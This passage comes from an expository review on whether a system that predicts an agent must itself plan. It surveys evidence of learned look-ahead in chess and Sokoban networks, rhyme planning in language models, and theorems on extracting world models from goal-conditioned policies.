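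A probe also identified the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. These results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in such positions. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead. They also tested only one line of play per puzzle, so their results do not show that the network compares alternatives.

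Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network represents longer sequences of moves and compares alternative lines. Probes could read the fifth move and, much less accurately, the seventh, which is the player's fourth turn. In 609 positions with two roughly equal first moves, replacing the activations on the square where the third move of one line would land often made the network more likely to start the other line. A search would also shift toward the other line if one started to look worse, so this is some evidence that the network compares lines by where they lead.

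Cruz could not rule out that the network uses sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing it on chess with slightly different rules. But failure on this test would be hard to interpret. If knights moved differently, a network that had learned to look ahead using their normal moves would also make mistakes, because its model of the game would be wrong.

Leela's task is also easier than most prediction of agents in one respect, since the search always tries to win and the network never has to infer a goal. Look-ahead helps to predict the search because the search is very strong. It might help Maia less, as Maia learned from human players, who often miss good moves. Researchers could find out by running the same tests on Maia.

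### Look-ahead that does not decide the answer

A network can also look ahead correctly and still make the wrong prediction. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read Leela's top-ranked move after each layer, as if the later layers did nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at an earlier layer but a different move ranked first in the final output. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

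Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved. The later layers seem to have overridden the look-ahead and favoured safer moves. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations to weaken the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them.

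They also ran these puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training targets, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The network had therefore mispredicted the planner even though its own look-ahead had found the planner's choice. Leela probably learned to prefer safe moves because they are usually right. Even if a predictor contains something like a planner, its predictions may come partly from other processes.

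### Strong chess without explicit search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave 15.3 billion examples. To play, the network estimates the value of every legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate.

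The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. The table compares it with other programs in a separate tournament, which used a different rating scale.

| Program | Searches while playing | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela with search | Yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
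| Stockfish, as used for training | Yes | 99.8% | 2711 |

The network can't have memorised the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that it learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The network might compute this approximation by following likely continuations from one layer to the next, or by recognising thousands of patterns that tend to make a position good or bad. Either method could produce strong play in new positions, so playing strength alone doesn't show which the network uses.

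Among smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with two or four layers solved at most 55% of the puzzles, while those with eight or more solved about 80%. This is weak evidence that the deeper networks plan, because following a line of play step by step and recognising a complicated pattern both take several layers.

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning, sometimes switching between different ways of giving checkmate without making progress. Either a lack of planning or the training data could explain this equally well. Stockfish's estimates had been set to 100% for every forced checkmate, whether it took three moves or ten, so training didn't favour the faster one. Jenner and colleagues think this network may have learned to look ahead as Leela did, since the two are similar in design and strength. Testing that would require the same kind of interventions.

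### Networks that learn to plan their own actions

The most detailed account of learned planning comes from studies of networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. Arthur Guez and others (2019) designed a network for such tasks that runs its layers three times before each action and carries its activations over to the next action. It learns from rewards, without a built-in planner or a model of what pushes do. It solves more puzzles if it gets extra time to compute before its first move.

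Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that this network forms plans that influence its actions. These plans appeared during training at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra thinking time. Slides for the paper also give preliminary evidence of planning in a network that, like Leela's, does not carry activations over from one action to the next.

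Taufeeque et al. (2024) tested the plans on difficult puzzles. A probe predicted the direction of box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the activations to send a box in a chosen direction worked 49% of the time, and in 82.5% of cases the researchers could send it in at least one new direction without getting it obviously stuck. A probe for the player's movements was also fairly accurate, but changing the activations it read had the intended effect only 7% of the time, or 21% by the looser measure. Being able to read a future action from a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that information.

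Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds a plan. It stores possible paths as activations on a grid that matches the puzzle, with separate sets of activations for each direction. The process has four main parts:

1. The network starts short paths at the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet.
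3. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase it.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the path information the network had stored from the previous step, the share of puzzles it solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing other stored information caused a drop of only 10.5%, but that test erased fewer sets of activations. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, yet it solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 grid after they strengthened the connections that extend paths. Memorised routes would not explain this result.

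The 2024 study found no sign that the network evaluates several plans and picks the best, though with low confidence. The later work shows two paths competing. The network usually picks the shorter one, without calculating lengths, because that path connects the box to the target first. The network is an unusual planner, but it does use a partial model of what each move does to find a sequence that reaches the goal.

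These networks choose their own actions, so they show that training can produce a planner, but not that predicting another agent requires one. They do weaken the argument that systems like ToMnet contain no planner because nobody designed one into them. A direct test would be to look for representations of an agent's later steps in ToMnet's activations and check whether changing those representations alters ToMnet's prediction of the agent's next step.

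### Rhymes and other people's plans

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it might prepare for a word well before writing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and others reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects possible rhyme words before it writes the line that will end with one. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations apply only to the prompts the researchers studied, whereas their own analysis of the Sokoban network's connections applies to any input.

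*What's the plan?* (2026) looks for two signs of planning in rhyming couplets. In forward planning, the model already represents the second line's rhyme when it reaches the end of the first line. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to the rhyme. The study reports evidence of planning in 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

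*Where's the Plan?* (2026) sets out a stricter test than probing. A model completing a couplet whose first line ends in "fright" might end the second with "night". Researchers can replace the activations at one point in the model with those from a couplet that needs a different rhyme, such as one for "rain". If the second line now tends to end in a word like "train", the model was using the information stored at that point. A probe might find the rhyme in many places where this replacement would change nothing.

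Choosing a rhyme early shows that a model can aim for a later word, but not that it compares different sequences of words, and it is little evidence of how the model predicts people. Suppose a language model is continuing a story about the man who walks to the station, and the story has mentioned that the bridge is closed. The model might have the word "underpass" ready before it starts the next sentence, which would be planning its own text. It could have arrived at the word by comparing the man's routes, or just because stories about closed bridges often mention another way across.

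To separate these possibilities, researchers could give the model a written description of a small street network with a blockage far along one route. They would check whether the model's activations encode the man's later turns when it predicts his first one. They would then replace the activations for the blocked street with those for an open one. If the model compares routes, its prediction should change only when opening the street would give the man a faster way to the station.

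Language models can also plan in the text they produce, which *What's the plan?* calls explicit planning. A model might list the man's routes, add up the time for each and predict that he will take the fastest. If its prediction depends on those calculations, it has run a planner to predict him, even if it does no planning in its activations. Researchers can test for this dependence by changing one of the times in the text and checking whether the predicted route changes.

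## When must a predictor compute what a planner computes?

Some networks learn to look ahead, but they might have done their job just as well by other means. The best argument that an accurate predictor has to plan starts from how many situations it must get right:

1. The agent plans well in many different situations.
2. The predictor is accurate across those situations, including new ones.
3. The predictor is too small to store an answer for each situation.
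4. Therefore, the predictor computes something equivalent to planning.

### Too many mazes to store

A maze of 30 squares, each either wall or floor, has 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible layouts. The agent and its goal can be on any two floor squares, which brings the number of cases to about 234 billion. A table that lists one of four directions for each case would take up 58 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. But the maze that Baker and colleagues used has 153 squares, which allows 2¹⁵³, or about 10⁴⁶, layouts. No device could store a table that large, but a short value iteration program can compute the direction for any of these layouts.

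The first premise is false for many agents, such as commuters who follow a habit. Even an agent that plans well can be easy to predict if there are few walls, because it will usually just walk towards its goal. The argument works only in situations where the best first step depends on something far away.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how one measures accuracy. Suppose the agent's best first step is towards its goal in 95% of mazes and away from it in the other 5%. A predictor that always predicts a step towards the goal is 95% accurate on average, although it is wrong in every maze where planning makes a difference.

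The third premise rules out large tables as well as the four-entry one from earlier, but a compact predictor can use other methods. Suppose a left corridor of nine squares and a right corridor of eleven both lead to the goal. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to place walls in them. The rule "go left if the left corridor has no wall, otherwise go right" gives the best first step in every layout that has a route to the goal.

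That rule works only because there are two possible routes, but more general methods exist. In a maze without loops, a program can shade in every dead end, then every new dead end this creates, until only the route from the agent to its goal is left. The program never compares sequences of actions or adds up their costs, yet it always finds the route, including in new layouts and for new goals. If a hole in a wall creates a loop, the shading may leave two routes, and the program has no way to pick the shorter one.

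The argument shows only that an accurate predictor's answer must change whenever a distant wall would change the agent's first step. In that sense, the predictor must compute what the planner computes, but it doesn't have to search to do so.

### Reusing the results of earlier planning

A predictor can also store the results of planning in a form that covers more than one situation, such as the value function V(s), which gives the remaining cost from each square to a goal. An observer who has V for goal A can predict the agent's next step from any square by comparing the values of the neighbouring squares. If someone moves a wall or the agent wants B instead, the observer may need new values. Stored values can also fail far from the goal if value iteration stopped too early. After three passes in a long corridor, every square three or more steps from the goal has a value of 3, so an observer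 cannot tell which way an agent five steps away will go.

A successor representation stores how often an agent is likely to visit each place later. Suppose people who turn left at a junction later visit the bakery 0.6 times on average and the bank 0.2 times, while people who turn right visit the bakery 0.1 times and the bank 0.7 times. For someone who values the bakery at 3 and the bank at 1, turning left is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2, and turning right is worth 1. If the bank's value rises to 5, left is worth 2.8 and right is worth 3.8, so an observer can now predict a right turn without searching for a route.

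The counts describe past behavior, which limits their use to an observer. If nobody in the record went to the museum, its count is zero on both sides, and the record doesn't help predict someone who wants to go there. If a street closes, the counts become out of date. Successor representations also usually give less weight to later visits. If the weight falls by 10% with each step, a visit 50 steps away counts for only 0.005, and a small error in the record can hide it.

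A third option is to train a network to reproduce a planner's answers on many mazes, as Ruoss and colleagues did with a chess engine. The resulting network, called a distilled policy, takes the maze and the goal as inputs, so it can adapt to changes in either.

| Stored result | A wall moves | The goal changes | The route gets longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function for one goal | Fails if the wall affects the costs | Fails | Fails beyond the distance covered |
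| Successor representation | Fails if the wall affects the visits | Works if past behaviour included good routes to the new goal | Becomes unreliable as distant visits count for less |
| Distilled policy | Works if training covered similar layouts | Works if training covered similar goals | May fail beyond the lengths seen in training |

The network's design can also limit how far information travels across the grid. If each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares, a network with 15 layers cannot respond to a wall 20 squares away. Calling a policy "distilled" describes only how it was trained, and it may have learned to search internally.

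### Extracting a model from a policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the theoretical result closest to the argument from size. The result concerns goal-conditioned policies, which take the history so far and a goal, and return an action. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

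The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in and doesn't choose at random. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

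Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for goals of depth 11 and 0.06 for goals of depth 101. If actions always have the same result, as in the maze, P is 0 or 1 and the error is zero.

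The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a sticky gate opens on 80% of pushes. The agent first steps left to bet that the gate will open at most k times in the next ten pushes, or right to bet that it will open more than k times. When k is 7, "more than 7" has a probability of 0.68, so a perfect agent steps right. When k is 8, "at most 8" has a probability of 0.62, so it steps left. The switch at 8 gives an estimate of (8 − ½)/10 = 0.75. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at 80 and the estimate is 0.795. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment.

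Richens and colleagues also prove that the method cannot work on an agent that is good only at goals it must reach in a single step. Such an agent may know which action is most likely to succeed without knowing its probability of success.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At depth 100, the average error was 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.032 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. However, the agents were built to plan with a learned model, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover a model known to be there, not whether agents without a built-in model acquire one.

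### From agents to predictors

Suppose a program can predict what a competent agent would do next for any stated goal. It takes a history and a goal and returns an action, so it is itself a goal-conditioned policy, even if nobody uses it to act. Someone who followed its predictions would do about as well as the agent. If that is good enough to meet the theorem's conditions, a researcher could query the program with the same bets and extract a model of the environment from its answers.

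High average accuracy does not guarantee this. A predictor that is right about 99% of steps might get the first step towards one goal wrong every time and so never achieve that goal. The theorem also does not apply to a perfect predictor of an incompetent agent, because anyone who followed its predictions would fail as often as the agent does.

Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts well according to its own model of the world, the method recovers that model, even if the model is false. For example, if the agent wrongly thinks the gap in the wall is open, bets put to a good predictor of that agent should reveal a map in which the gap is open.

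The theorem concerns new goals in one environment, but the argument from size relied on new mazes. If a predictor receives a picture of each maze, the method may recover only the layout already in the picture. An earlier result by Richens and Everitt is closer to the case of new mazes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises it as showing that an agent that performs well across a family of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

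### A model without a search

Neither theorem shows that the predictor searches. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A giant table with the best action for every history and goal would also meet the conditions. Researchers could extract the gate's probability from this table, even though choosing an action from it requires only a lookup.

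Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, makes this limit clearer. In the gate example, an agent has to decide which bet is more likely to succeed, but it doesn't need an efficient way to reach the gate. Because the goals have no time limit, it can wander at random until it gets there and happens to push. The only reasoning it needs is the arithmetic behind the first choice. Cifuentes adds that the result might no longer hold if the agent also had to be quick, in which case finding a good route would matter.

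The theorem therefore leaves open whether systems that behave like agents must have an agent's internal structure, which usually includes some form of search. An Alignment Forum entry calls this the *agent structure problem*.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. This matters because predictors often give a probability for each action. The proof also covers agents that cannot see which state they are in, but only if the goals refer to the hidden states. When goals refer only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent may not need to know the environment at all.

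*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with one to do well on average over a set of test goals. This standard is more realistic for predictors, since researchers usually report a predictor's average accuracy. Nayebi also shows that when an agent can see only part of its situation, doing well on average requires a memory that distinguishes histories with different likely futures. In the food truck example, a predictor would have to remember whether the student had already looked round the corner. But Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. For example, a predictor need not represent whether a back door is locked if no prediction depends on it.

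A stronger objection to the original theorem is that few agents could meet its conditions at great depth. An agent that does 99% as well as possible on each subgoal will do only about 37% as well as possible on a sequence of 100. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that any suboptimal policy that considers only the current state and the goal will exceed any fixed limit on the failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The theorem still holds at any given depth, but accurate extraction cannot rely on increasing the depth n indefinitely. Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, which allows for an agent whose model is accurate for the transitions it depends on and poor elsewhere.

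A predictor may need even less if the agent always wants the same thing. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that policies optimal for a single reward function contain only part of the information about the environment. Likewise, the neighbour who predicts the man's walk to the station can be right every day without knowing anything about the streets on the far side of town.

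### Predicting an agent without knowing what it wants

Inverse planning divides an agent into a goal and a planner that pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether behaviour determines this division. They consider an observer who already knows what a person will do in every state. They count any rule that turns a reward function into a policy as a planner, even if it ignores the reward or does not look ahead.

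They prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. For example, at least four combinations fit the man's walk to the station:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To arrive early | He picks the best route for this |
| To arrive late | He picks the worst route for this |
| Nothing in particular | He makes this walk whatever he wants |
| To take exactly these steps | He takes whichever step is most rewarding now |

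Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a combination's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A few extra instructions turn any combination into one like those in the last two rows, so combinations of that kind are always close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the second row, also adds almost nothing to the program's length. They argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated because it has to specify every human bias, including how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate and why it changes what they will pay for wine by less.

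A predictor can therefore be perfect without settling what the agent wants, but it may still have to plan if it is also to be compact. The shortest program that predicts the man's behaviour in every possible town might be a route-finder with the station as its goal. It would still be a route-finder even if we described the man as wanting nothing and just walking this way.

Armstrong and Mindermann also note that a reward function is usually much shorter than a policy, especially in tasks that require planning. In the 153-square maze, a number from 1 to 153 can specify a goal, while a policy needs an action for every square. Representing goals is therefore practical for a compact predictor, which can change one number when the agent wants something else.

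### When each mechanism is likely

*What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* is about which features of an environment make goal-driven behaviour necessary. The same question applies to predictors' environments.

A planner approximation is most likely to be enough when the same few goals and layouts recur, or when training has covered most of the ways they vary. It is also a good choice when predictions must be fast, when occasional large errors do little harm, and when the agent acts from habit or looks only a step or two ahead.

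An internal planner becomes more useful when walls, goals and rules can change independently, because there are soon more combinations than training can cover. If someone adds a rule that agents can climb over bricks, a planner needs one change to its model, while a distilled policy may need thousands of new examples. The advantage is greatest when the agent plans well, its routes are long and the predictor has time to search. Even then, a method like shading in dead ends may work if the environment is regular enough.

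A predictor can reuse a planner only if it already has one for its own actions. ToMnet never moves through a maze itself, so it has no planner to reuse. People plan their own routes, and reusing that planner to predict others makes most sense when the others move, search and make mistakes much as the predictor does. None of the theorems gives a reason to prefer reuse over a separate copy, because both would make the same predictions.
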